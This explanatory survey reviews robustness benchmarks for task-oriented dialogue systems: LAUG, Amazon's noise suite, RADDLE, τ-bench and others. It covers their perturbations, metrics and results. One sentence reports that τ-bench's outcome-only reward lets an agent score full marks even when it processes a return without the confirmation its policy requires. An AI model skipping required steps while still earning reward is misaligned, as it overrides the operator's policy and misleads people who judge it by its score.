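# Robustness benchmarks for task-oriented dialogue systems: what each one perturbs and what it leaves untested

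## What is a task-oriented dialogue system, and what counts as a perturbation?

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a user to complete a defined task, such as booking a train, finding a hotel or arranging a refund. Voice assistants like Siri and Amazon Alexa handle such tasks, and companies use similar systems to reduce customer support costs. Unlike open-ended chat, these conversations have a correct outcome, such as the user having two tickets to Cambridge for Friday.

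Developers mostly train and test these systems on tidy conversations, in which users keep to the point and ask for things the system can supply. A robustness benchmark uses perturbations to measure how much worse a system does when the input departs from that clean data. A perturbation is a controlled change to a test input, or to the test conditions, that shows whether the system still does the right thing.

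### One request through the classic pipeline

*Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) uses the sentence "I want to go to Cambridge" as a running example. *RADDLE* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for systems with little training data, describes the classic design of a task-oriented dialogue system as four modules that run one after another.

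Natural language understanding comes first. It identifies the intent, meaning what the user wants (to book a train), and it fills slots. A slot is a detail that the task needs, such as the destination, and a value is its content, here Cambridge. The output is a dialogue act, which for this sentence might be `train { inform ( destination = Cambridge ) }`: a domain, a type of act, and one or more slot-value pairs. "Inform" means that the user supplies a constraint, while "request" would mean that the user wants a piece of information, such as a phone number. (Papers often call the act type an "intent" too, so the word has two senses in this literature. And Liu and colleagues file the Cambridge sentence under "attraction" rather than "train", which gives a fair idea of how arguable these labels can be.)

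Next, the dialogue state tracker adds the new pair to the dialogue state, the record of every slot and value the user has given so far. The system queries its database with that state and finds, say, forty trains. The policy module then selects the next action. With forty matches, the sensible action is to request the day of travel. Response generation turns that action into a sentence: "What day would you like to travel?"

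A spoken system adds a speech recogniser before these four modules and a speech synthesiser after them. Older trackers weighed several candidate transcripts against each other. Jacqmin, Rojas-Barahona and Favre (2022) point out in their survey *Do you follow me?* that the newer datasets contain only typed text, so research on tracking has largely moved away from speech. Newer systems often merge the four modules into a single neural network, but many still generate a dialogue state before the response.

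### The same request with an agent

An agent is a dialogue system that is built on a large language model and acts by calling software tools. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) set out a widely used test design for agents in *τ-bench*, which covers retail and airline customer service. The model receives a written policy and tools that read from or write to a database. If a user says "I want to go to Cambridge", an agent might call a train-search tool immediately or first ask for the day. It reads the search results, offers the user some options, and calls the booking tool once the user agrees. The whole conversation stays in the model's input, so no module has to record a dialogue state.

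In τ-bench, a second language model plays the user. It follows a hidden instruction that specifies the user's identity and goal, and it cannot see the tool calls. Some requests violate the policy. For example, the airline forbids changes to a basic economy ticket, so the agent has to refuse to make them but can offer to cancel and rebook instead.

The reward is 1 if the final database matches the only correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the information the user needed, and 0 otherwise. This scoring is fast and objective, but it does not check the steps the agent took. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can therefore score 1 even if it processes a return without the confirmation that the policy requires. They also define pass^k, the chance that all of k independent attempts at the same task succeed. For a task with c successes in n trials, the estimate is the number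 of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. An agent that succeeds in three of four trials has an estimated pass^1 of 0.75 and pass^2 of 0.5.

### MultiWOZ, F1 and joint goal accuracy

To score the older pipeline, researchers need conversations with correct labels at every turn. Many of the benchmarks take theirs from MultiWOZ (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a corpus of 10,438 typed conversations between a tourist and a clerk in Cambridge. It covers seven domains: restaurants, hotels, attractions, taxis, trains, hospitals and police. Researchers commonly drop hospitals and police when they study tracking because, as *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) explains, these domains have few dialogues and appear only in the training set. Trackers then have 30 combinations of domain and slot to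 fill. The original labels contain many errors, and Jacqmin and colleagues count four later versions that try to fix them, so a MultiWOZ score means little without its version number.

Slot F1 measures how well a system extracts slot-value pairs. Precision is the share of extracted pairs that are right, recall is the share of right pairs that the system extracted, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

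Suppose a user gives a destination, a day and an arrival time, and the system extracts the right destination, the wrong day and no arrival time. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3, and F1 is 0.4. Liu and colleagues use an overall F1 over dialogue acts because one turn can contain several acts.

Joint goal accuracy (JGA) is much stricter. It is the share of turns at which every slot and value in the tracked state is correct, and the state accumulates. Here a tracker mistakes the destination for the place of departure in the first turn and makes no further mistake:

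| Turn | User adds | Correct state | Tracked state | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | destination | destination = Cambridge | departure = Cambridge | no |
| 2 | day | destination = Cambridge, day = Friday | departure = Cambridge, day = Friday | no |
| 3 | party size | destination = Cambridge, day = Friday, people = 2 | departure = Cambridge, day = Friday, people = 2 | no |

With this one mistake, the tracker's JGA is 0 out of 3. Its slot F1 over the pairs added at each turn is 0.67, because two of the three additions are right. Its slot accuracy, which is computed over all 30 domain-slot combinations and counts correctly empty slots as right, is 93.3 percent.

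Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022) work through a real MultiWOZ dialogue of this sort in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*. The tracker makes a mistake at the third of six turns and never recovers, so its JGA is 33.33 percent. One later prediction marked wrong is the name of a church, which the user had just accepted but the annotators had left out. Dey et al. also object to slot accuracy, because a tracker that predicts nothing would score about 81 percent on MultiWOZ 2.1. They propose a compromise metric that gradually reduces the penalty for earlier mistakes. When eleven people rated 100 conversations, neither the new metric nor JGA correlated highly with their satisfaction (0.37 and 0.33, respectively).

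*Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) examined 642 test dialogues, out of 999, that ended in a wrong state, and found that the first error usually came near the beginning. The same perturbation therefore lowers joint goal accuracy (JGA) far more in the first turn than in the last, so a large drop in a robustness test can come from a few early errors. JGA remains the standard metric, and *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026) uses it alongside slot accuracy.

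### Why clean test data mislead

Crowd workers produced the MultiWOZ dialogues in a Wizard-of-Oz set-up, in which one person plays the user and another plays the system. The user followed a script, for example to find a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, book it for three people and five nights from Monday, and get the reference number. Even changes of mind were scripted. Some goals deliberately matched nothing in the database, and for these the script included a fallback (if no restaurant serves Australasian food, try British). Peng and colleagues describe these users as "perfect", meaning that they are precise and concise and stick to the goal.

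Budzianowski and colleagues split the MultiWOZ corpus at random and kept 1,000 dialogues for testing, so any habits the script encouraged appear in both the training and test sets. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that held-out data share the biases of the training data, so a good score on them can overstate real-world performance. Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020) show in *CoCo* that the slot values in MultiWOZ's training and test sets also overlap.

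### Ten ways to disturb a conversation

The benchmarks use roughly ten types of perturbation. Some change the user's words, and others change the user's goals or behavior. Two types change nothing about the user. These are tool faults and schema changes, which reword the written description of a service that the system reads as input.

| Perturbation | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Can you get me to Cambridge?" | Record Cambridge as before |
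| Typing noise | "I wnat to go to Cambridge" | Record Cambridge as before |
| Speech recognition error | "for 3 people" becomes "free people" | Recover the three, or ask |
| Disfluency | "I want to go to Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge" | Record Cambridge only |
| Unseen entity | "I want to go to Liverpool", with no Liverpool in the training data | Record Liverpool |
| Changed goal | "I want to go to Cambridge on Friday, for eight people" | Record the extra slots as well |
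| Out-of-domain utterance | A remark about the sunny weather in mid-booking | Recognise it as off-task and keep the state |
| Changed schema | `FindHomeByArea` becomes `SearchByLocation` | Serve the same request under the new name |
| Uncooperative behaviour | A demand for a window seat that the booking tool cannot reserve | Decline the seat, book the train |
| Tool fault | The train search times out | Retry, use another tool, or hand over to a person |

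The renamed intent comes from *SGD-X* (Lee, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), for which crowd workers rewrote service descriptions. The window seat is an example from *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilds part of MultiWOZ as an agent environment. Its other uncooperative users chat about unrelated things, lose their temper, or send fragments like "Book train, 2". A timeout is easy to notice, but some tool faults return no explicit error. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) models three of these (partial data, stale values and false information), along with six that do return an error. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu and Pedersen, 2026) also injects incomplete and inconsistent returns.

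Word error rate measures speech recognition errors. It is the number of substituted, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. If "For three people" is transcribed as "free people", one word is substituted and one is missing out of three, so the rate is 67 percent. The measure treats all words alike. In "I want to go to Cambridge", an error in "want" and an error in "Cambridge" each count as one word in six, though only the second changes the destination.

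### What should change, and who chose the input

Ribeiro and colleagues took two kinds of test from software engineering. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, such as adding a typo. A directional test changes the input in a way that should change the output in a known way. Which kind of test an edit belongs to depends on the task. In their work on sentiment analysis, swapping one city or country for another is an invariance test, because an angry tweet about an airline stays angry if the flight's destination changes from Cuba to Canada. In a booking system the same swap is directional, so if the user's request names another city instead of Cambridge, the tracker must record the new city.

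Speech errors fit this scheme badly. For the traveller, the booking should stay the same even if "Leicester" is misheard as "Lester". But Liu and colleagues change the correct label to match the faulty transcript, so a model can get full marks for "Lester". With agents, the outcome is usually what has to stay the same. The conversation can vary in response to a rude user or a failed search, as long as the database is correct at the end.

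Both Li and colleagues and Peng and colleagues distinguish their work from adversarial testing. An adversarial input is one that the tester selected because it makes a model fail, typically by repeatedly editing a sentence while monitoring the model's outputs or internal gradients. The resulting sentences are often ones no user would write. Natural variation is based on what users do and is chosen without reference to the model under test. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Liu and colleagues add self-corrections to slot values with the stated aim of fooling models, but people do correct themselves this way, and no model's output guided the choice.

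A benchmark can also introduce natural disturbances at an unnatural rate. Chen and colleagues give each tool call a 60 percent chance of returning a clean result by default, which they call an "intentionally severe stress test". A drop in score under such conditions is decent evidence about which disturbances a system cannot handle, but much weaker evidence about how often it would fail in service.

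### Full-shot, few-shot and zero-shot

How well a system handles perturbations also depends on its training data. Full-shot means training on the whole training set, which for MultiWOZ is 8,438 dialogues. Few-shot means training on a few examples of the task, which in RADDLE is 50 dialogues per domain. Zero-shot means training on no examples of the task. Lee and colleagues describe how schemas make this possible for a tracker, which learns to interpret written descriptions by training on other services and is then given only the description of a new one.

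The agents in τ-bench are zero-shot in a looser sense. Nobody trained them on its retail or airline tasks, and they work from the policy and tools they are given, but their underlying language models were trained on a vast amount of public text. That text may include MultiWOZ, which has been online since 2018.

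## How much do rewording, typing noise and disfluency hurt fully trained language understanding?

Natural language understanding is the first module of the classic pipeline, so its mistakes reach the tracker, the database query and the reply. Between 2019 and 2021, three groups measured how much rewording and noise add to those mistakes in models trained on full training sets. In their tests, paraphrases lowered one model's score by about 5 points and another's accuracy from 87 to 29 percent. Much of the difference between these drops comes from how the researchers made and selected their test sentences.

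### How LAUG rewrites a sentence

Liu and colleagues built LAUG, a toolkit that uses four methods to rewrite the user's sentences in an existing corpus and leaves the system's turns unchanged. Each method has a rule for labeling the rewritten sentences, because rewriting can change a sentence's meaning.

LAUG's word perturbation changes about one word in ten by replacing words with synonyms or by inserting, swapping or deleting words. It skips slot values, so the dialogue act stays the same, but the result is not always good English, as in the paper's example "I wishing to go to Cambridge". LAUG also replaces some slot values with names from the database or the web that are not in the training data. For example, it changes Cambridge to Liverpool and updates the label to match. The test set's single score therefore combines invariance tests, where the label should stay the same, with directional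 tests, where it should change.

For paraphrasing, LAUG uses SC-GPT, a language model that writes a sentence from a dialogue act alone. Given a train, a destination of Cambridge and an arrival time of 20:45, it can produce "Yes, to Cambridge, and I would like to arrive by 20:45." That sentence omits the word "train", as people do once the topic is clear. To teach the model when to leave the domain out, Liu and colleagues mark the dialogue act whenever a user brings up a domain for the first time. SC-GPT writes about 16 tokens on average with the mark and about 13 without it. To keep the label unchanged, a matching program looks for the slot values in the new sentence, restores any garbled ones, and discards sentences with missing or extra information.

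LAUG's speech method converts each sentence to audio with a text-to-speech program, then transcribes it with a speech recogniser, DeepSpeech2. LAUG updates the label to match the transcript, for example by changing "Leicester" to "Lester". If a value is too garbled for the matching program to find, LAUG deletes it from the label, so a model isn't penalised for missing it. The score therefore excludes some of the errors that would hurt a traveller most.

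The last method keeps the label unchanged and inserts pauses ("um"), repeats, false starts ("I just I want to go") and self-corrections. A network trained on Switchboard, a corpus of recorded telephone conversations, places the pauses and repeats. The filler words and correction phrases follow their frequencies in that corpus.

| Method | May the label change? | Words changed | Slot values changed | Sentence accepted | Label accepted |
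|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word perturbation | Only with a replaced slot value | 16.0% | 36.3% | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| Paraphrasing | No | 74.4% | 13.3% | 97.1% | 97.7% |
| Speech recognition | Yes, to match the transcript | 14.5% | 40.8% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Disfluency | No | 30.4% | 0.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The last two columns come from a human check of 1,000 sentences from each MultiWOZ test set. Annotators judged whether each sentence was reasonable and whether its automatic label was right. Paraphrases and disfluencies had to preserve the meaning to count as reasonable, but for speech the annotators only compared pronunciation. The 95.1 percent therefore means that the mishearings are plausible, but a listener might still be unable to work out what the user wanted.

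### What the models lost on MultiWOZ

Liu and colleagues trained five models on the original MultiWOZ data and scored them by F1 over dialogue acts, averaged over five runs. They also ran the tests on Frames, a smaller corpus. BERT is a pretrained language model that Google released in 2018 and that developers fine-tune for particular tasks. ToD-BERT is a version with extra training on task-oriented dialogues. MILU and CopyNet are older designs without such pretraining.

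| Model | Clean | Word perturbation | Paraphrase | Speech recognition | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.40 | 90.96 | 88.51 | 82.35 | 85.98 |
| ToD-BERT | 93.28 | 91.27 | 88.95 | 81.16 | 87.18 |
| MILU | 91.33 | 88.26 | 87.20 | 77.98 | 83.67 |
| CopyNet | 90.97 | 85.25 | 87.40 | 71.06 | 77.66 |

BERT loses 2.4 points to word perturbation, 4.9 to paraphrases, 7.4 to disfluency and 11.1 to speech recognition errors. GPT-2, the fifth model, loses 6.9 on average. Some models with similar clean scores differ widely on perturbed input. CopyNet, for example, trails BERT by 2.4 points on clean text but by 11.3 on misrecognised speech.

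A small drop in score under perturbation can also mislead, because a model with a low clean score can lose few points and still do worse on perturbed input. MILU normally predicts the domain and intent first and then tags the slots. When Liu and colleagues made it predict everything in one step, its average drop shrank from 7.05 points to 2.61, but its clean score fell to 85.52 and its average on the perturbed sets was 82.91, below the two-step version's 84.28. Models should therefore be compared on their perturbed scores as well as their drops.

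Self-corrections cause most of the loss from disfluency. Removing them raises BERT's score on the disfluency set by 5.07 points, out of the 7.42 it had lost. Removing the pauses raises it by 2.08 points. False starts hardly matter, and repeats do no measurable harm. In one test sentence, the traveller wants to arrive in "King's College sorry, i mean Cambridge". BERT and GPT-2 both gave King's College as the destination, MILU gave "king", and CopyNet found no destination.

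Newer models also struggle with self-corrections. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a test of voice agents that call tools, found that they cope reasonably well with fillers and hesitations, but even the best of them, GPT-Realtime, fails more than 40 percent of the self-correction scenarios. The paper attributes this to agents committing to a value before the correction arrives, which differs from BERT's problem, since BERT had the whole sentence and still picked the wrong city. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) likewise found that fillers and pauses do little harm to speech models, but repetitions, which barely affected BERT, changed the models' interpretation more often. Outside dialogue, *Mind the Pause* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned language models still lose accuracy on disfluent transcripts in question answering and translation.

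Liu and colleagues then doubled the training data by adding perturbed sentences, with equal numbers from each of the four methods. BERT's average score on the perturbed test sets rose from 86.95 to 91.06, and its clean score barely changed. BERT gained 7.51 points on speech and 6.73 on disfluency, but only 1.27 on word perturbation and 0.94 on paraphrases, which became its lowest-scoring test set.

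One likely reason is that the same programs produced the training noise and the test noise. The correction phrases come from a limited set, so a model can learn to ignore whatever precedes "sorry, I mean". Rewording has no comparable shortcut. The gains on speech and disfluency therefore show that BERT can learn LAUG's version of these problems, but not that it can handle people who hesitate and correct themselves.

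### Seven kinds of noise in Amazon's suite

*On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021), a paper from Amazon, applies seven kinds of noise common in production traffic to two older datasets of queries with no surrounding conversation. ATIS contains questions about flights, and SNIPS contains commands to a voice assistant.

Trained annotators wrote the test sentences for five of the seven kinds of noise. Programs produced the other two, one by capitalizing every letter and the other by misspelling 15 percent of the words, using a public collection of errors people had made. Each noisy test set has a clean version of the same sentences, and the clean row below averages over these versions. The model is a fine-tuned BERT.

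| Noise | Made by | Sentences, ATIS / SNIPS | ATIS intent accuracy | ATIS slot F1 | SNIPS intent accuracy | SNIPS slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 97.9 | 94.5 | 98.3 | 97.0 |
| Abbreviations ("2" for "to") | People | 99 / 98 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 97.6 | 88.1 |
| Capitals | Program | 893 / 700 | 72.2 | 22.7 | 23.3 | 5.0 |
| Misspellings ("flite") | Program | 893 / 700 | 97.4 | 86.5 | 98.7 | 91.2 |
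| Word forms ("start booking") | People | 115 / 101 | 97.4 | 94.7 | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| Paraphrases | People | 217 / 197 | 77.8 | 89.8 | 98.5 | 94.9 |
| Punctuation | People | 243 / none | 98.9 | 87.8 | – | – |
| Synonyms ("reserve" for "book") | People | 225 / 201 | 76.8 | 91.0 | 98.5 | 96.3 |

Sengupta and colleagues report average losses of 13.5 percent in intent accuracy and 18.9 points in slot F1. Capitals account for most of both losses. A simple average over the thirteen noisy sets gives drops of about 12 and 17 points from the clean results, but without the two sets in capitals, both drops are about 5 points.

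Writing the input in full capitals cuts BERT's slot F1 on ATIS from 94.5 to 22.7, although the words stay the same. The drop comes mainly from how BERT splits text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The version that Sengupta and colleagues used is case-sensitive and its vocabulary has few words in full capitals, so it breaks "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD". Such fragments were very rare in its training data, so the model fails to identify which of them make up a city. The researchers brought the score back to 94.9 simply by capitalising half of the words in the training data. Converting all input to lower case would also remove the problem.

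Misspellings have a smaller effect and are harder to remove by normalising the text. They hardly affected BERT's intent classification, but they lowered slot F1 by 8 points on ATIS, where "nite" for "night" did more harm than "suntday" for "Sunday".

Language models with no training on the task can also misidentify the intent of noisy queries. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 models of up to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, on 500 voice-assistant queries. Among the 28 models with a reasonable clean score, random typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 25.9 points, while swapping neighbouring words lowered it by 2.2 on average. With typos, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had the best clean accuracy, fell from 71.8 to about 60 percent, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 62.4 to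 about 61. These figures come from a single random draw of typos, so the exact order of the models could change.

In Ganesh and colleagues' tests, lower-casing the queries changed the scores of all 28 models by exactly 0.0 points, which suggests that the queries were already in lower case and the tests did not cover capitals. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) used typos from Wikipedia's edit history instead of random ones and found that they hurt the performance of every model it tested, across six languages.

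#### Why ATIS suffers more than SNIPS

Replacing words with synonyms lowers BERT's intent accuracy by about 20 points on ATIS but doesn't lower it on SNIPS. Sengupta and colleagues trace the difference to the training data. In ATIS, the word "flight" nearly always goes with the intent to find a flight, and "plane" goes with questions about aircraft. A model can do very well by learning those two associations, but it then fails when someone asks for a plane to Boston. Outside its slot values, ATIS has about half as many different words as SNIPS (430 against 842), even though its sentences are longer.

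So the same kind of rewording can be harmless or serious, depending on how narrow the training data are. A company whose training data contain a small set of stock phrases will probably see a result closer to the one on ATIS. SNIPS has also become so easy that it no longer separates models well, even without noise. Of the 41 models that Ganesh and colleagues tested, 32 exceed 80 percent on it with no training.

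Some of these numbers are imprecise because the test sets are small. In a set of 99 sentences, each sentence is worth about one point, and the 95 percent margin of error around an accuracy of 85.5 is about 7 points either way. The apparent loss of 0.7 points for abbreviations on SNIPS corresponds to less than one sentence.

#### What the annotators left alone

Sengupta and colleagues told the annotators to change only the words outside the slot values. In "book a flight from San Jose to NYC", an annotator could change "book" or "to" but not the cities. This keeps the labels valid with little effort, but real users also vary the slot values, typing "Philly", a hotel's nickname, or half of a restaurant's name.

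The slot scores for synonyms and paraphrases, which are only 3 to 5 points below those on clean text in ATIS, therefore measure how well BERT finds an unchanged city name in an unfamiliar sentence, not how well it recognizes a city name written in an unfamiliar way. Capitals and misspellings do change the slot values, and both cause large drops in slot scores. Abbreviations lower the score by 16.5 points on ATIS even with every value intact, so abbreviating the values as well might well lower it further.

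LAUG shares part of this gap, because the new names it substitutes are all properly written. Neither suite combines different kinds of noise on purpose, though a hurried user may well abbreviate, misspell and reword in one message. *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs* (2023) built a test with combined noise from SNIPS, mixing typos, speech errors and added irrelevant text.

### Does training against one kind of noise help with another?

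Sengupta and colleagues found that training on one kind of variation often improves accuracy on another. Adding automatically generated synonyms to the ATIS training data raised intent accuracy on human-written paraphrases from 77.8 to 91.0. Training on paraphrases raised accuracy on synonyms from 76.8 to 91.8, slightly more than training on synonyms did.

The LAUG results point the other way. Liu and colleagues retrained BERT with one kind of noise left out of the training data and then tested it on the missing kind:

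| Test set | No noise in training | The other three kinds | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word perturbation | 90.96 | 90.94 | 92.23 |
| Paraphrase | 88.51 | 88.62 | 89.45 |
| Speech recognition | 82.35 | 83.48 | 89.86 |
| Disfluency | 85.98 | 85.22 | 92.71 |

BERT's scores in the middle column are little or no higher than in the left one, so learning mostly did not carry over from one kind of perturbation to another. The only noticeable gain was on speech recognition, 1.13 points out of a possible 7.51, and training on the other three kinds made BERT slightly worse on disfluency. MILU shows the same pattern.

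These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the large transfer at Amazon is in intent accuracy, while LAUG's F1 also requires the right slots and values. Training on synonyms raised slot F1 on ATIS paraphrases by 0.6 points, and training on paraphrases lowered it on synonyms by 0.9 points. Liu and colleagues found similarly small changes.

Intent accuracy on ATIS was also unusually easy to improve. Anything that stops the model from relying on "flight" and "plane" should raise its score on every kind of rewording, and the results fit this. Training with added punctuation raised accuracy on paraphrases to 87.5, and training with capitals raised it to 83.6, though neither adds new words. Splitting words at random points during training, with no added noise, raised it to 87.2. On SNIPS, rewording had not lowered intent accuracy, so there was no loss to recover.

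In the Amazon experiments, training on one kind of noise sometimes improved slot filling on another kind that damages text in the same way. Misspellings and abbreviations both leave BERT with unfamiliar word pieces, and training on misspellings raised slot F1 on ATIS abbreviations from 78.0 to 87.8. It also raised the score on capitals from 22.7 to 50.1, although Sengupta and colleagues describe capitals as independent of the other six kinds of noise. Their description holds on SNIPS, where the score on capitals stayed at 5. LAUG could not have detected this kind of transfer because it has no test of misspelled words.

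The two papers come closest to disagreeing about rewording. Training on LAUG's word perturbations, which include synonyms, did not improve BERT's performance on paraphrases. This may be because synonyms were only one of several operations in that part of the training data, so BERT saw relatively few of them. Or MultiWOZ may lack a shortcut as crude as the one in ATIS. Running LAUG's leave-one-out test on ATIS intents would help separate these explanations, but neither paper includes it.

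It is safer for system builders to assume that each kind of noise needs its own training examples. Sengupta and colleagues' best general recipe takes roughly this approach. It mixes all the kinds of noise in tuned proportions and gains 10.8 percent in intent accuracy and 15 points in slot F1 on average. Capitals also inflate these averages. On SNIPS, training on capitals alone achieves 12.5 of the 13.1 points gained in intent accuracy and 14.0 of the 15.6 gained in slot F1.

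### Paraphrases chosen because a model failed

Unlike LAUG and the Amazon suite, *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues, 2019) used a model when selecting test sentences, which explains most of the drop from 87 to 29 percent.

Researchers at Facebook translated each test query about weather or alarms into Czech or Spanish and back, and kept the five best versions. They produced more variants with a network that encodes a sentence, adds noise to the encoding and decodes the result. Most of these rewordings were harmless and labelling them all by hand would have been expensive, so the researchers ran their base model on all of them and sampled only from those that changed its predicted intent. One of these changed "Restart alarm for school" to "reboot the alarm for school".

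Two annotators then relabelled each selected sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators discarded meaningless or ambiguous sentences. The new labels were necessary because a prediction that changes when a sentence is reworded can still be correct. For example, "Pause the alarm" may look like a paraphrase of "Cancel the alarm", but the two have different intents in this dataset.

Averaged over four test sets, the base model got the intent and every slot right for 87.1 percent of the original queries and 29.2 percent of the selected paraphrases. The second figure covers only paraphrases that had changed the model's predicted intent, so it does not measure accuracy on paraphrases in general. Estimating how often rewording would cause errors in service would require knowing how rare such paraphrases were. The selection also misses paraphrases that cause only slot errors.

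A score on such a set depends on which model's failures it contains. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 paraphrases, and 30 of those failures are shared. Both models are 90 percent accurate, but on a test set made of the first model's failures, the first scores 0 percent and the second scores 70 percent. A set made of the second model's failures would reverse the result.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect outside dialogue, on tests of inference and common sense. They used 18 models in turn to filter out the easy examples, then ranked all 18 on what remained. The ranking changed with the choice of filter, and nearly every model dropped several places on the set that its own pretrained version had filtered. Stronger filters also left more examples whose labels human annotators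 had disagreed on. Einolghozati and colleagues reduced the problem of disputed labels by relabelling their sentences and removing the ambiguous ones, but their test set still depends on the base model.

Building the set from the base model's own errors also complicates the test of remedies, because another model might score higher merely by making different errors. That probably explains only a small part of the improvement, since an ensemble of five retrained copies of the base model reached just 31.2 percent and one variant with a changed training objective fell to 25.3. Adding back-translated sentences to the training data raised the average to 40.3, including a smaller gain on the variants from the noisy network, which used no translation. The best combination of methods reached 41.3 percent but lowered accuracy on the original queries by 3.5 points.

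## What changes when a system has only fifty training dialogues, or none?

The models in LAUG and the Amazon suite were trained on full training sets. A company adding a new service rarely has one and may start with a few dozen labelled conversations. RADDLE tests systems trained on that little data. In its clean test, the model SOLOIST tracks the whole dialogue state correctly at 53 percent of turns, and typos cut this to 23 percent. It is hard to tell how much of this drop comes from the shortage of training data, because few-shot and full-data results usually differ in several other ways.

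### How the RADDLE tests were made

Peng and colleagues took the attraction, train, hotel and restaurant domains from MultiWOZ 2.0. They allowed 50 training dialogues for each, a number they thought users could realistically supply. The clean test set has 100 dialogues for attractions and 200 for each of the other three domains.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote the rewordings. They saw one user turn with the conversation so far and wrote four new versions of that turn: a paraphrase, a wordier version, a shorter version and one with typos. They were told to repeat any slot values exactly, and they earned 50 cents for a job of one to two minutes.

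In one of the dialogues, a visitor to Cambridge wants to tour a college and tells the system that the entrance fee is not an issue. The short version of this turn is "do not care about fee". The wordy version adds a question the original user never asked, about whether paying brings anything extra. The typo version of a later turn begins "Plz tell me addr", which is abbreviation more than misspelling.

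To simulate speech errors, Peng and colleagues turned the text into synthetic audio, added background noise and ran a speech recogniser on it. The transcripts have a word error rate of 30 percent. In the Cambridge dialogue, "what's available" becomes "once available" and "postcode" becomes "postcard". LAUG changes the correct label to match a faulty transcript, but in RADDLE the system should still work out what the user meant.

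Two further tests use other material:

- **Unseen entities.** These come from a separate reminder domain with 50 training and 400 test examples. A program simulated the dialogues and replaced slot values with new ones, and workers then rewrote the text to sound natural. Peng and colleagues chose reminders because the system has few possible actions there, so the score mostly reflects how well it tracks new values.
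- **Out-of-domain utterances.** These interrupt conversations about attractions, as when the user remarks that it is a sunny day. The training set includes such interruptions, drawn from an older dialogue corpus called DSTC. The 800 test examples draw on DSTC too, and also on Reddit, Twitter and a Stanford corpus.

The reminder test has no matching version with familiar values, so its score measures how well a system does with new names but not how much the new names lower the score.

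Peng and colleagues also set up an online leaderboard where researchers could upload their systems' outputs for scoring. They encouraged entrants to limit fine-tuning to about an hour on one graphics processor, so that nobody could win by using more computing power. It is unclear whether the site still works. Microsoft's web page for their paper has the abstract but no rankings.

### What SOLOIST lost

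SOLOIST, which the same group had developed in 2020, is a single language model that does the work of the tracker, the policy and the response generator. It reads the dialogue history s and writes the dialogue state b. A database lookup with that state returns a result c, and the model then writes a response r with placeholders for names and numbers, which a later step fills in. Its training objective adds three parts:

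L = log p(b | s) + log p(r | c, b, s) + L_C

The first two parts reward the model for producing the correct state and response. L_C rewards it for distinguishing matching combinations of history, state and response from mismatched ones.

Before fine-tuning on the 50 dialogues, SOLOIST trains on large public dialogue corpora, so only the target domain is new to it. Peng and colleagues compare it with GPT-2, which has the same design without that extra training, and with DAMD, an older system made of separate neural modules.

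They score state tracking by joint goal accuracy (JGA) and whole responses by a Combined score:

Combined = 0.5 × (Inform + Success) + BLEU

Inform is the percentage of dialogues in which the system offers a suitable place or train. Success is the percentage in which it also supplies everything the user asked for, such as a phone number. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a human reply. The combined score is the average of Inform and Success, plus BLEU. A system with 80 for Inform, 65 for Success and 15 for BLEU gets 72.5 + 15 = 87.5. The maximum is 200, so the score is not a percentage.

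| Test set | GPT-2, JGA | SOLOIST, JGA | SOLOIST with adversarial training, JGA | SOLOIST, Combined | SOLOIST with adversarial training, Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40.52 | 53.17 | 55.47 | 76.13 | 79.06 |
| Paraphrase | 31.36 | 40.27 | 42.11 | 64.89 | 71.13 |
| Shorter | 28.82 | 37.18 | 38.28 | 63.61 | 69.89 |
| Wordier | 30.40 | 38.21 | 40.02 | 65.71 | 69.36 |
| Typos | 22.31 | 22.73 | 23.30 | 57.77 | 63.17 |
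| Speech errors | 31.41 | 36.81 | 39.02 | 70.48 | 72.33 |

Typos lower scores the most by far. Peng and colleagues write that typos reduce both metrics by 10 to 20 points, which fits GPT-2's JGA (down 18 points) and the Combined scores. But SOLOIST's JGA falls by 30.4 points, more than half of its clean score. DAMD's JGA falls by only 8.9 points, but that takes it from 14.18 to 5.33.

SOLOIST's extra dialogue training also gives it little advantage on text with typos. It leads GPT-2 by 12.7 points on clean text and by 8 to 9 points on the other three kinds of rewording, but by only 0.4 points with typos. Training on many other conversations seems to help a model with unfamiliar phrasing but hardly at all with misspelled words.

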